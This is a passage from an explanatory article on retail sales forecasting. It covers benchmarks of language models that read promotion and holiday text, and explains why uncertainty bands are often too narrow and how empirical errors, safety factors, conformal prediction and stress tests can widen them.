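A language model can read the same promotion plan as a planner and apply it to thousands of products. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for using text in forecasts. Each of its 71 tasks combines a series of numbers with a text that the researchers wrote by hand. In one task, the text lists the days when a cash machine will be out of service, so a model that uses this information should forecast no withdrawals on those days.

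Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta that the researchers simply asked for a forecast, performed best. With the text, its error score was 67.1% lower than without it and about half that of the best purely numerical model. GPT-4o ranked slightly better on the average task but had a much worse overall score because of a few extreme failures, which the researchers defined as forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the actual values.

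These tasks were easier than a planner's job in that the text was nearly always relevant and always true. Where it described an invented event, the researchers altered the data to match. The retail tasks also used cash withdrawals rather than sales of goods.

The language models' training data may also have included the outcomes. Williams and colleagues reduced this risk by using recent data where they could, and sometimes by adding noise or shifting dates, but they could not rule it out. Newer benchmarks are stricter. *LEAF* (2026) uses only test periods after the models' training data ends, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduced TimesX, a collection of real series and texts with built-in safeguards against leaks. According to *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026), which cites the TimesX work, language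 models' forecast errors rise markedly when the test periods fall after the models' training data ends.

*ReasonCast* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test on retail sales that largely avoids this problem. The test used private data on 15,696 product categories from Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The language model, Qwen3-32B, came out in April 2025, and the test weeks ran from November 2025 to May 2026. The model received only event information recorded before each forecast date.

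In their system, the numerical model Chronos-2 makes a seven-day forecast from past sales. The language model reads descriptions of coming holidays, promotions and price changes and estimates whether each event will raise or lower sales, by how much, and in what pattern over the week. Another network uses these estimates to adjust the forecast. The table gives total error as a share of sales. The first two rows cover only categories whose sales had responded strongly to such events in the past.

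| Test weeks | Chronos-2 as published | Chronos-2 with further training | With event text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 55.4% | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| Major online sales | 24.6% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| M5 weeks with events | 34.4% | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| Stable weeks | 7.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

Most of the improvement in holiday weeks came from training Chronos-2 further on the company's own sales data. The text helped most around holidays and major sales events and made little difference on the Walmart data from M5, which had been public for years before the test.

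In stable weeks, using the text made forecasts less accurate, much as planners' small changes do. The full system therefore lets the language model leave the numerical forecast unchanged. The language model did so in both stable weeks tested, which kept the error at 7.9%. But even in the final version, using text made about 15% of the forecasts worse.

Yang and colleagues also fed the system false information by reversing the language model's estimates. Error rose in 13 of the 15 test weeks, by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 25 points in the worst week. A retailer that gives such a system an overoptimistic promotion plan should therefore expect an overoptimistic forecast. This matters because newer retail systems such as *TimeHF 2.0* (2026) let users describe in ordinary language how they expect demand to respond.

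*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) imitates a planner who learns from experience. Chronos-2 again makes a forecast from past sales alone. GPT-5 mini then rates the likely effect of each known input, such as a promotion or holiday, on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. It uses these ratings to choose how much to change the forecast.

Once the actual sales are known, the forecast error alone doesn't show which rating was wrong. If a shop sells more than expected during a rainy promotion, the model may have underrated the promotion or overrated the rain. The program generates four alternative sets of ratings, calculates the change each would have produced, and picks the set that best matches the outcome. It stores that set as an example for later forecasts only if the set would have improved on the original forecast.

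JudgeCast reduced the average error by 8.7% when forecasting daily sales at the Rossmann drugstores 48 days ahead. Without the stored examples, the error was only 5% lower than Chronos-2's if the language model changed the forecast directly, and 6% higher if it rated the inputs first. When the program stored the original ratings that had improved a forecast, without looking for better ones, the error was 24% higher.

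These gains don't show that a retailer needs a language model to use its promotion plan. A numerical network tested by Meyer and colleagues cut its error on daily Rossmann sales by 43% when it received the known inputs directly, although the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Kwon and colleagues also tested JudgeCast on data sets where giving the inputs directly to Chronos-2 had made it less accurate. JudgeCast reduced the average error by 4.0% on orders at the online grocer Rohlik and by 0.6% on M5.

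A language model may be more useful when the inputs are unreliable, for example because promotions run late. On Nordic electricity prices, feeding accurate inputs directly to Chronos-2 reduced squared error by 37%, compared with 22% for JudgeCast. When the researchers shifted one input by 12 hours, feeding the inputs directly gave almost no gain, while JudgeCast still reduced squared error by 14%. But the main paper reports no check for data leakage, and the Rossmann and M5 sales were public long before GPT-5 mini existed, so its training data may include them.

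### Causes nobody has mentioned

In all these tests, someone had already given the model information about what was coming. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a language model can contribute knowledge of its own. Language models improved on standard ordering algorithms, partly by detecting changes in demand and supply disruptions, and partly by using knowledge of when products sell. For example, a model can predict that blazer sales will rise towards autumn even if the sales records are too short to show it. People improved the results further, sometimes by pointing the model to a recent jump in demand. But any clothing buyer already knows that blazers are seasonal, and a jump in demand is visible only once it has begun.

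Planners can look for less obvious causes with a *premortem*, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. A team imagines that the forecast has already failed badly, and each member writes down possible reasons before the group compares lists. Treating the failure as a fact makes it easier to raise doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal. At the filter firm, a salesperson might write that a big customer launched its own brand, and an engineer might write that the city improved its tap water.

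Even a correct list of causes may do little for the forecast itself. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new rival will take 200 filters a month from the firm, and that this estimate is right. The planner can respond in several ways:

- Cutting the forecast by the full 200 is wrong nine times in ten, and the mean squared error from this cause is 0.9 × 200² = 36,000.
- Ignoring the rival gives 0.1 × 200² = 4,000.
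- Cutting the forecast by 10% of 200, or 20 filters, gives the lowest possible value, 3,600.

The best response removes only a tenth of the squared error from this cause. The firm gains more if the list prompts someone to find out whether the rival is coming, for example by asking shops what they plan to stock next year.

Past cases can help forecasters estimate the size of an effect, which was the harder part of the smartphone forecasts for 2026. In the *structured analogies* method, experts list similar past situations, rate how similar each one is, and base the forecast on what happened in them. Abolghasemi and colleagues cite a study by Green and Armstrong (2007) in which the method was more accurate than unaided judgment, though that study was about decisions in conflicts, not sales. The method also can't help with a cause that nobody has thought of.

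A language model can list hundreds of possible causes in seconds, so planners could use one for a premortem. Testing whether this helps is difficult, because a model trained on news from 2026 will name a memory shortage as a threat to that year's phone sales. A fair test would have to collect the list before the outcome is known. It would also need a probability for each cause, since a long enough list will include almost anything that happens.

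## Why are stated uncertainty bands often too narrow?

A planner can partly allow for unlisted causes by giving a range of likely sales along with a single forecast. But the usual formula for the range counts only the random shocks within one fixed model. It omits errors in the weights, a wrong choice of model, errors in forecasting the predictors, and shifts in the level of sales. Sales therefore fall outside the range more often than they should, although in some tests the ranges were accurate or even too wide.

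### The standard band

The common formula for a 95% band is:

band = forecast ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the forecast error

Forecasters often calculate uncertainty bands by assuming that errors follow the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average and 80% lie within 1.28.

The water-filter firm's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 100 filters one month ahead and 140 twelve months ahead, so its 95% bands are ±196 and ±274 filters. After a month with sales of 1,200, its twelve-month forecast is 1,003, with a band from 729 to 1,277. This band is exactly right because the firm knows its model and the model does not change.

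Sales will sometimes fall outside even a correct band. If a firm draws a 95% band for each of the next twelve months and the errors are independent, sales have a 46% chance of leaving the band at least once. At the filter firm, errors in neighboring months are related, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

### What the formula leaves out

In *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993), Chatfield discussed why bands tend to be too narrow. He restated his reasons in a 1998 chapter, *Prediction intervals*, which is separate from the textbook section of the same name. The table applies these reasons to versions of the filter firm. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the band.

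| What the band ignores | Example, twelve months ahead | Coverage of the "95%" band |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights | The firm estimates its average and carry-over from five years of data | 94% |
| Error in the growth rate | Sales are a random walk with growth estimated from two years of data | 89% |
| Wrong model | The firm thinks 90% of a departure carries over, but 100% does | 79% |
| Error in forecast predictors | The band treats the future housing index as known | 76% |
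| Moderate level shift | Average sales fall by 150 just after the forecast | 82% |
| Large level shift | Average sales fall by 400 just after the forecast | 20% |

Error in the weights usually does the least harm. Chatfield notes that it shrinks as the record gets longer, though it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially at long horizons and in models with many weights. The statistician Peter Ellis isolated this error in a simulation, *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016). He gave the software the correct form of the model, so it had to estimate only the weights from 90 observations. The resulting 80% and 95% bands contained the next ten values slightly less often than stated. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) covers only this kind of error, on the grounds that forecasters need reliable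 bands in the basic case before they can deal with other kinds of error.

A wrong model can cause much larger errors in the width of the band. Chatfield describes two models that both fitted the same data plausibly. One assumed that the series returned to a fixed average. The other did not, so its band was much wider. The series then rose sharply, and the wider band proved more realistic, although an analyst might have rejected it beforehand as too wide to be useful.

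His chapter also describes a study by David Draper (1995) of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed widely, yet none of the ten bands contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within the chosen model made up about 20% of the total variance. A band based only on that 20% is 45% as wide as it should be. If errors are normally distributed, a band meant to contain 95% of outcomes would then contain about 62%.

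Uncertainty bands become even narrower when analysts try many models on the same data, keep the one that fits best, and calculate the band as if they had known the model all along. Faraway and Chatfield (1998) fitted neural networks to the airline data, a well-known series. The standard deviation of one-step-ahead errors on new data was typically about twice that of errors on the data used for fitting. A 95% band based on the fitted errors would therefore contain only about 67% of new outcomes. The gap was larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better.

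Predictors add another source of error because their future values must also be forecast. At the filter firm, a band that treats the future housing index as known is ±118 filters at every horizon. Even if the firm forecasts the index as well as possible, that band contains 87% of outcomes one month ahead and 76% twelve months ahead. If the firm instead uses the latest index value as its forecast, twelve-month coverage drops to 65%. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that bands are especially likely to be too narrow for models that forecast from assumed drivers of sales.

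When sales shift to a new level, the share of outcomes that fall inside the band depends on the size of the shift, and nearly all the misses fall on the same side. Chatfield thought that no method of calculating a forecast or a band was likely to succeed after a sudden change in structure.

The normal distribution can also describe the errors poorly. Suppose a slow-moving item sells one unit a week on average, and customers arrive independently. The formula gives a band from −0.96 to 2.96 units. Sales fall within it in 92% of weeks, close to the intended 95%, but every miss is a week of unusually high demand, when the shop is most likely to run out.

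### Measured coverage

A single firm can hardly check its own bands, because it has few outcomes to compare them with. Even if an 80% band is correct and the errors are independent, eight or fewer of twelve outcomes will fall inside it about one time in five. Most of the evidence therefore comes from large collections of time series.

In *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987), Spyros Makridakis and colleagues tested uncertainty bands on the 1,001 series of the first M competition. The bands contained about the right share of the data used for fitting. But for most series, methods and horizons, far more of the later values fell outside the bands than the theory implied.

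In a 2014 post on his blog Hyndsight, *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Rob Hyndman reports that 95% bands from exponential smoothing may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centered on zero, their standard deviation must have been between 1.3 and 1.9 times the value used to calculate the bands.

The two most accurate methods in the 2018 M4 competition also gave 95% bands that contained the actual values about 95% of the time. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the organizers knew of no earlier methods that had done so. Earlier ones had considerably understated the uncertainty.

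M5 included a separate contest on uncertainty in Walmart's sales. As *The M5 uncertainty competition* explains, entrants had to forecast nine points of the probability distribution for each of 42,840 series. These points define bands of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. The scoring rule penalized wide bands as well as misses, so an entry's rank alone doesn't show how often actual sales fell within its bands.

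### Accurate for items, too narrow for stores

Iyer and Dabbeeru built their bands from past forecast errors instead of the standard formula. For each test period, they took a model's errors from earlier test periods, scaled them to each series, and added their 10th and 90th percentiles to the new forecast to get the ends of the 80% band. These errors already include the effects of estimated weights and a wrong model. They don't include errors in forecasting prices and promotions, because the models received the actual values.

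The table shows how many outcomes the 80% bands held in the eight-week and 28-day tests, averaged over nine data sets.

| Quantity forecast | World model | LightGBM | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item in one store | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| One item across all stores | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| One store, all items | 65% | 68% | 66% |
| Chain total | 75% | 81% | 80% |

The bands for single items in single stores have almost perfect coverage on average, but coverage varies widely between data sets. For the combined forecast, it was between 71% and 76% on five data sets, 80% on one, and between 88% and 94% on the other three. The bands were too narrow for frozen entrees, for example, and too wide for painkillers.

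Iyer and Dabbeeru say coverage was low for stores, and for items across stores, because errors were smaller in the earlier periods than in the next. They advise anyone who plans staffing from the store-level band to use a wider one.

### Errors that many items share

Shared errors could produce such a gap, although this is an inference and not something the study tested. Adding up items cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose 100 items sell equally well, each forecast has a typical error of 30%, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is:

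30% × √((1 + 99 × ρ) ÷ 100)

With independent errors this is 3.0%. With a correlation of only 0.05 it is 7.3%, so a planner who assumes independence will make the band less than half as wide as it should be. The mistake grows with the number of items:

| Number of items | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.05 | Coverage of a 95% band that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 95% |
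| 10 | 9.5% | 11.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 6.8% | 22% |

A correlation of 0.05 between two items is easy to miss, because an estimate from 60 months of data has a standard error of about 0.13.

Iyer and Dabbeeru avoided this mistake by basing the bands for each level on past errors at that level. But errors shared across items could still have made their bands too narrow. Errors on single items are mostly chance, and each past period provides thousands of examples of them. A heat wave or a rival's sale affects a whole store at once, so each period provides only a few independent examples of that kind of error. The three to five scored periods per data set may not include a bad one, in which case the bands could be too narrow to cover the next bad period.

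If this were the whole explanation, the chain total should have had the worst coverage, and it didn't. But the coverage figures for the total are rough, and for the world model they ranged from 48% to 92% between data sets. Iyer and Dabbeeru had also started pooling errors from all horizons at levels with few past errors, after their first bands for the totals held far fewer outcomes than intended.

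### Bands that are wide enough, or too wide

Standard bands are sometimes wide enough. In *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, Ellis tested exponential smoothing on data from several forecasting competitions. On seasonal tourism data, the bands contained at least the stated share of outcomes. In the M3 competition this was true only of monthly series, and in the first M competition it was never true. He concluded that coverage depends on the subject of the data and tends to be more accurate for data recorded more often.

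Slow-moving goods can make bands too wide. Iyer and Dabbeeru's 80% bands contained the largest shares of outcomes on the M5 (94%) and analgesics (91%) data sets. In both, more than half of the item-store periods had no sales. If an item sells nothing on 60% of days and one unit on another 34%, a band of zero contains 60% of days and a band of zero to one contains 94%, so no whole-unit band starting at zero can contain exactly 80%. Iyer and Dabbeeru also rounded the ends of the bands outward on these data, which matters most when sales are small.

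Besides misusing the square-root rule, planners can make the band for a total too wide by separately adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the items' bands. This treats the items' errors as perfectly correlated. For the 100 items above, it would give a typical error of 30% for the total, when the true figure is 7.3%.

A band can be too wide in one month and too narrow in another. When a product's seasonal swings grow with its sales, forecast errors tend to be larger near the seasonal peak, as Chatfield and Yar (1991) found for one version of Holt-Winters smoothing. A toy maker that used the same band width all year would probably understate its risk in December and overstate it in February.

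### People's own ranges

Chatfield's *Prediction intervals* chapter concludes that ranges set by judgment are generally too narrow because people are overconfident. It cites a research summary by Wright, Lawrence and Collopy (1996), which called the evidence on the accuracy of such ranges "not very encouraging".

Evidence from sales departments is harder to find, partly because many never wrote a range down. According to Chatfield, Dalrymple's 1987 survey of sales forecasting in the United States found that most companies did not regularly produce bands for their internal forecasts. When planners change a forecast, there is also no clear rule for how to change its band.

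If the uncertainty band moves with an adjusted forecast, it can end up in the wrong place. When the retailer's planners in the earlier study raised a forecast, the new forecast was typically 39% too high, so actual sales were about 28% below it. A seemingly cautious range of ±25% around the new forecast would have missed actual sales at least half the time.

The spread between experts' forecasts is also a poor substitute for an uncertainty band. In late 2025, four research firms' smartphone forecasts for 2026 were within about two percentage points of each other. A year later, all four looked more than ten points too high, because the firms had underestimated the same memory shortage.

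## How can a band be widened for causes nobody can name?

A firm can make some allowance for causes it cannot name by basing its band on past forecast errors, which include the effects of events that nobody had foreseen at the time. It can also widen the band by a safety factor, add an explicit chance of a level shift, or adjust the width after every miss. All these methods rely on future surprises resembling past ones in frequency and size. A wider band also requires the firm to prepare for a larger range of sales.

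### Past errors at the same horizon

Iyer and Dabbeeru built their bands from past errors, a method that Williams and Goodman published in 1971. A firm building a twelve-month band needs the errors from its earlier twelve-month forecasts, because one-month errors leave out most of what can happen in a year. Meteorologists use the same method to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's likely track.

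*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on the US government's Annual Energy Outlook, which forecasts energy prices, production and consumption many years ahead without giving probabilities. The researchers built bands for 18 quantities from the record of 1985 to 2002, then tested them on the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They compared four versions using a score that rewards a distribution for being narrow and close to the outcome.

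| Source of the band | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal distribution with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| Past errors as they were | 2 |

The last version, the original method, did worst because it also corrects for past bias. If earlier forecasts were typically 5% too high, it moves the whole band down. But the Outlook's bias was seldom consistent, so the correction usually made the forecast worse. The normal distribution also extends beyond the largest error on record, which a band made from the errors themselves can't do.

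The range of past errors is a less reliable band when the record is short. If past and future errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the next error has a probability of (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1) of falling between the lowest and highest of n past errors. A firm that has made five annual plans has five errors, and the sixth has only a 67% chance of falling within their range. The firm would need 39 past errors to raise that chance to 95%.

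Assuming a normal distribution helps, but an estimate of the spread from only five errors is still typically off by about 30%. The firm should therefore multiply the estimated standard deviation by 2.57 instead of 1.96, which makes the band 31% wider.

Analysts sometimes avoid the wait by using the model's errors on its training data. In *Forecasting crude oil futures price with energy uncertainty*, researchers added randomly chosen training errors to each forecast 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the band. These bands contained about 94.6% of outcomes one month ahead and 92.4% three months ahead. The shortfall from 95% is much smaller than the one for the neural networks fitted to the airline data.

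The method also assumes that the errors are stationary, meaning that their distribution doesn't change over time. Kaack and colleagues doubt this holds for energy, since technology, regulations and the government's own models have all changed. They found that the bands worked reasonably well anyway, but caution that this isn't guaranteed to continue.

### A safety factor from past surprises

Many firms have no archive of old forecasts, or have only just started forecasting a product. They can still calculate a band in the usual way and then multiply its width by a factor based on how overconfident similar forecasts have been.

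*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) describes how to find the factor. The analyst collects old forecasts with a low, a middle and a high figure, and assumes that the forecasters gave the low-to-high range a 68% chance of containing the outcome. Half the range is then one standard deviation. For each forecast, the analyst divides the distance between the outcome and the middle figure by this standard deviation. If the forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly, only about 5% of the resulting ratios will be above 2.

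Shlyakhter examined the United Nations' 1972 projections of each country's population in 1985, and American energy projections for 1990 made three, five and seven years earlier. Far more of the actual values fell outside the stated ranges than should have if the ranges were right. The three-year energy projections had somewhat smaller errors than the seven-year ones, but also narrower ranges, so they were about equally overconfident. Projections for broad sectors of the economy were no more reliable, relative to their stated ranges, than those for narrow sectors.

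He describes overconfidence with a single number, u. The true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown factor, which is at least 1 and follows the upper half of a bell curve centred on 1 with spread u. He found that u was about 1 for measurements of physical constants and about 3 for the population and energy projections. The table shows what his formula implies.

| u | Coverage of a stated 95% band | Multiply the band by |
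|---|---|---|
| 0 (no overconfidence) | 95% | 1 |
| 1 (physical constants) | 74% | 2.0 |
| 3 (population and energy) | 52% | 4.2 |

A sales forecaster can't simply borrow the factor for energy. It would widen the water-filter firm's twelve-month band from ±274 filters to ±1,140, a range that includes negative sales. The firm should estimate a factor from its own record or from similar products. If 95% of its past outcomes were within 3.1 stated standard deviations of the forecast, it would multiply its bands by 3.1 ÷ 1.96, or about 1.6.

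Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, say the approach can be used in any field with a history of forecasts. They also warn against triangular distributions, which did even worse than the normal distribution because they put no probability outside the stated low and high figures.

Even these factors may be too small, because Shlyakhter left out the most extreme cases. He excluded 31 of 164 countries for extreme errors, some of them due to migration that nobody had anticipated, which is the kind of cause the factors are supposed to cover. He also excluded more than a quarter of the energy projections, though some of these may have had huge ratios only because the stated range was tiny.

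He also concedes that a standard factor doesn't reflect the quality of the individual forecast, so it penalizes careful forecasters for others' overconfidence. He recommends stating the factor openly and applying it last, so that a reader who disagrees can remove it.

### Adding a chance of a level shift

A safety factor widens every band by the same proportion. But the chance of a level shift grows with the horizon, so a one-month band needs less widening than a twelve-month band.

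Suppose again that a shift has a 3% chance of occurring in any month, which makes 31% over twelve months. When one comes, it moves the filter firm's average sales by 400, up or down with equal probability. The standard band of ±274 contains 95% of outcomes without a shift and 18% with one:

coverage = 0.694 × 95% + 0.306 × 18.4% = 72%

To cover 95% of all outcomes again, the firm has to widen the band to about ±540 filters. The table gives the same calculation for shorter horizons, assuming that a shift takes full effect at once and that no second shift follows.

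| Months ahead | Chance of a shift | Standard band | Its coverage | Band that restores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | ±196 | 92% | ±230 |
| 3 | 9% | ±258 | 88% | ±390 |
| 6 | 17% | ±273 | 82% | ±475 |
| 12 | 31% | ±274 | 72% | ±540 |

The standard band hardly widens after the third month, while the adjusted band keeps growing. If shifts instead take effect gradually, as the firm's 70% carry-over implies, late-year shifts have less time to affect sales. In that case, the standard twelve-month band contains about 77% of outcomes, and the adjusted band is about ±480.

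The band's width depends more on the size of the shifts than on how often they occur. Halving the chance of a shift reduces the twelve-month band from ±540 to ±465, but doubling the size of the shifts increases it to about ±940. Firms know little about either the size or the frequency. At 3% a month, one product averages fewer than two shifts in five years, so a firm would have to pool the records of many products to estimate them.

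A single band also doesn't show how likely different sales figures are. In this example, sales of 1,300 are unlikely because they are too high for a year without a shift and rather low for a year after an upward one. The firm could tell its planners more by giving them the ordinary band of 729 to 1,277 and adding that there is a 31% chance of a shift, after which sales would be around 600 or 1,400.

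### Adjusting the band after each miss

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn any model's errors into bands with a known coverage. For a 90% band, the analyst collects the model's errors on data it was not fitted to and finds the width that would have contained about 90% of them. The coverage is guaranteed if the errors are *exchangeable*, which means that any ordering of them would have been equally likely. A level shift violates this condition, because the errors after it tend to be larger than those before.

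Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed 90% with a level that moves. After each outcome, the analyst updates the share of misses that the next band should allow:

next allowed share = current allowed share + γ × (target share − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the allowed share from 10% to 9.55%, so the next band has to contain 90.45% of past errors. A hit raises it to 10.05%, which makes the next band slightly narrower.

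Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Bands with a fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

They also proved that coverage approaches the target in the long run, whatever process produces the data. With these settings, the gap between actual and target coverage after T outcomes is at most 181 ÷ T. That limit falls to five percentage points after 3,620 outcomes, which is about ten years of daily data or 300 years of monthly data. A step size ten times larger cuts this to 380 months but makes the band's width much more erratic.

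The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. A firm's bands could be too wide for nine calm years and miss actual sales throughout the tenth, and still have the right coverage overall.

Moreover, the rule can only set the band's width from past errors. If a new shift causes errors larger than any of those, even a band based on the largest past error will be too narrow. After 23 misses in a row, the allowed share in the example falls below zero, and the method gives an infinitely wide band.

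### Why the twelve-month band reacts late

An analyst working with daily stock data learns the next day whether the result fell outside the band, but a firm that makes a twelve-month forecast has to wait a year.

Suppose that each month the filter firm forecasts sales for the same month a year later, and its average sales fall in March 2027. It made the forecast for that month in March 2026. When that forecast misses, the firm widens the next band it issues, which is for March 2028. By then it has already issued the bands for April 2027 to February 2028, and may have ordered materials based on them.

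The new forecasts may be fine, because the firm can base them on the lower sales, but it can't check the first of them until March 2028. Until then, sales keep falling outside the bands of old forecasts, and each miss widens the band around a new forecast that may not need it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the late information is still useful for the period being forecast.

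*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024, revised November 2026) adapts the method to several horizons at once. It sets the upper and lower ends of each band separately, using three adjustments. The first moves an end outward after a miss and slightly inward after a hit. The second responds to the accumulated number of misses. The third predicts the coming error from related errors, since a forecast that is too high for month eleven is usually too high for month twelve as well.

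They prove that long-run coverage reaches at least the target at every horizon, without assumptions about how the data change. The delay still weakens the guarantee over shorter periods. After ten years of monthly outcomes, the delay term alone allows coverage at the twelve-month horizon to fall 20 percentage points short of the target (2 × 12 ÷ 120).

In one test, they forecast monthly spending in cafes, restaurants and takeaways in Victoria, Australia, up to a year ahead. The table compares their method with a delayed version of the simple rule. The target was 90%, and widths are in millions of dollars.

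| Months ahead | Simple rule: coverage | Simple rule: median width | Wang and Hyndman: coverage | Wang and Hyndman: median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 65 | 88.9% | 63 |
| 3 | 91.3% | 96 | 89.3% | 108 |
| 6 | 91.6% | 126 | 90.9% | 179 |
| 9 | 86.1% | 162 | 89.8% | 169 |
| 12 | 85.5% | 182 | 91.6% | 297 |

At twelve months, the new method's coverage was closer to the target than the simple rule's, but its typical band was 64% wider. Its coverage was also steadier, falling to 83% in the worst stretch of the test, compared with 68% for the simple rule. At six months, the extra width had no benefit.

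The comparison gives the simple rule an advantage, because Wang and Hyndman chose its step size using the test data. With the usual step size of 0.005, its coverage was too low from the eighth month on. The data also end in December 2019, so the test doesn't show how either method would have performed when restaurants closed a few months later.

The method can also widen a band to account for predictors whose future values are unknown. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, Wang and Hyndman replaced a predictor's true future values with forecasts. This made the bands for three steps ahead 8% wider when the predictor varied little and 97% wider when it varied a lot, and coverage stayed close to 90%. The filter firm's band that treated the housing index as known had no such correction.

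### Other results from 2026

Wang and Girolimetto (2026) report a similar pattern from their own experiment in *conformalForecast*, a software package for these methods. Average coverage was generally close to the target, but coverage over shorter periods varied with the method and the horizon.

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) runs several versions of the rule together to avoid choosing one step size. On electricity demand in the Chinese city of Ordos, a weighted combination of them kept coverage near 90% with narrower bands than a standard method. Selecting a single version gave even narrower bands, but coverage fell with three of the four forecasting models.

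Another approach is to detect when conditions have changed and recalibrate the bands. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) demonstrates this on an artificial monthly series whose average jumps and whose random variation doubles after 300 months. The bands widened around the break and contained 94% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. That overall figure doesn't show how many of the misses came just after the break, when a firm would be most exposed.

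### Scenarios and stress tests

Some planners prefer to describe particular futures. A *scenario* is a consistent account of what might happen, such as a housing slump in which filter sales fall to 700 a month. A *stress test* applies a severe scenario to the firm's plans to see whether it would run out of cash or storage space.

Neither needs a probability. If six months of sales at 600 would bankrupt the filter firm, it can decide to keep a larger reserve without knowing whether a rival, a recession or something else would cause the fall. A stress test is therefore useful against unknown causes, as long as the firm sets the size of the fall directly and doesn't limit it to the worst event on its list.

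Readers who treat a set of scenarios as an uncertainty band can greatly underestimate the uncertainty. In the Annual Energy Outlook, the government publishes a main forecast along with high and low scenarios, each of which changes a few assumptions. Kaack and colleagues found that the range from the lowest scenario to the highest contained only 14% of actual values in their test. The government had never said how likely outcomes were to fall within that range.

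Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing scenarios alongside a band based on past errors. The band shows how far off the forecast might be, and the scenarios describe how such an error could happen.

### Estimating the chance of a new cause

A firm that records the reasons for its large misses can estimate how often the next one will have a cause it has never seen before. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of causes that have appeared exactly once:

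chance that the next cause is new = causes seen once ÷ all recorded misses

Suppose the filter firm has recorded 20 large misses over ten years. Late promotions caused five, a big customer's delayed orders caused four, and heat waves caused three. Each of the other eight had a cause of its own. The chance that the next large miss has a new cause is then about 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

Each of those eight causes has appeared only once, which suggests that many others have yet to appear. If every cause had recurred several times, the list would probably be nearly complete.

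With only 20 misses the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The estimate also depends on how the firm sorts its causes. A factory fire and a port strike count as one recurring cause if the firm files both under "supply problems", but if it records every detail, every cause is unique and the estimate is 100%. The estimate also assumes that the misses are independent and that the chance of each cause stays the same, which is doubtful over ten years.

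The result is a share of the large misses, so the firm also needs to know how often large misses occur. If there are two a year, it should expect 0.8 misses a year from new causes. If those occur at random, the chance of at least one in the coming year is 55%. To widen the band, the firm still has to assume a size for such misses, perhaps the typical size of the eight whose causes each produced only one miss.

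Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed, and language researchers use it for words missing from a text sample. It is not a standard forecasting tool. The forecasting review by Petropoulos and colleagues covers more than a hundred topics, including fat tails and scenarios, but has no section on it. Some firm or researcher may well have tried it on forecast errors, but none of the sales forecasting studies described so far used it.

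### What past surprises can't show

All these methods face the objection that no record of past events can limit the size of an unprecedented one. In 1972, the US Department of the Interior forecast energy use in 2000 by extending two decades of steady growth at 3.6% a year, according to a Berkeley Lab article. The oil embargo came the next year. The forecast was 201 exajoules and actual use was 105, according to another version of the article. A band based on errors from those two steady decades would almost certainly have been too narrow. The smartphone slump of 2026, the steepest on record, also lay outside the range of earlier annual changes.

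The objection is correct, and better statistics won't remove it. Wang and Hyndman cite a proof that a method must generally give bands of infinite expected width if it guarantees coverage in each particular situation, not just on average, without assumptions about the distribution. The proof applies even to independent data from an unchanging source.

A band can be useful without limiting the worst case. Even a correct 95% band misses one outcome in twenty, sometimes by a lot. Its accuracy depends on surprises in general remaining about as common and as large as before, which is more plausible than any particular surprise recurring. For rare events that could ruin the firm, a stress test is a better guide than the edge of a band.

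### Scoring a band for both faults

The opposite objection is that a band wide enough to always contain actual sales is useless. Anyone can achieve 100% coverage by forecasting sales between zero and a billion, so coverage alone can't show whether a widening method works.

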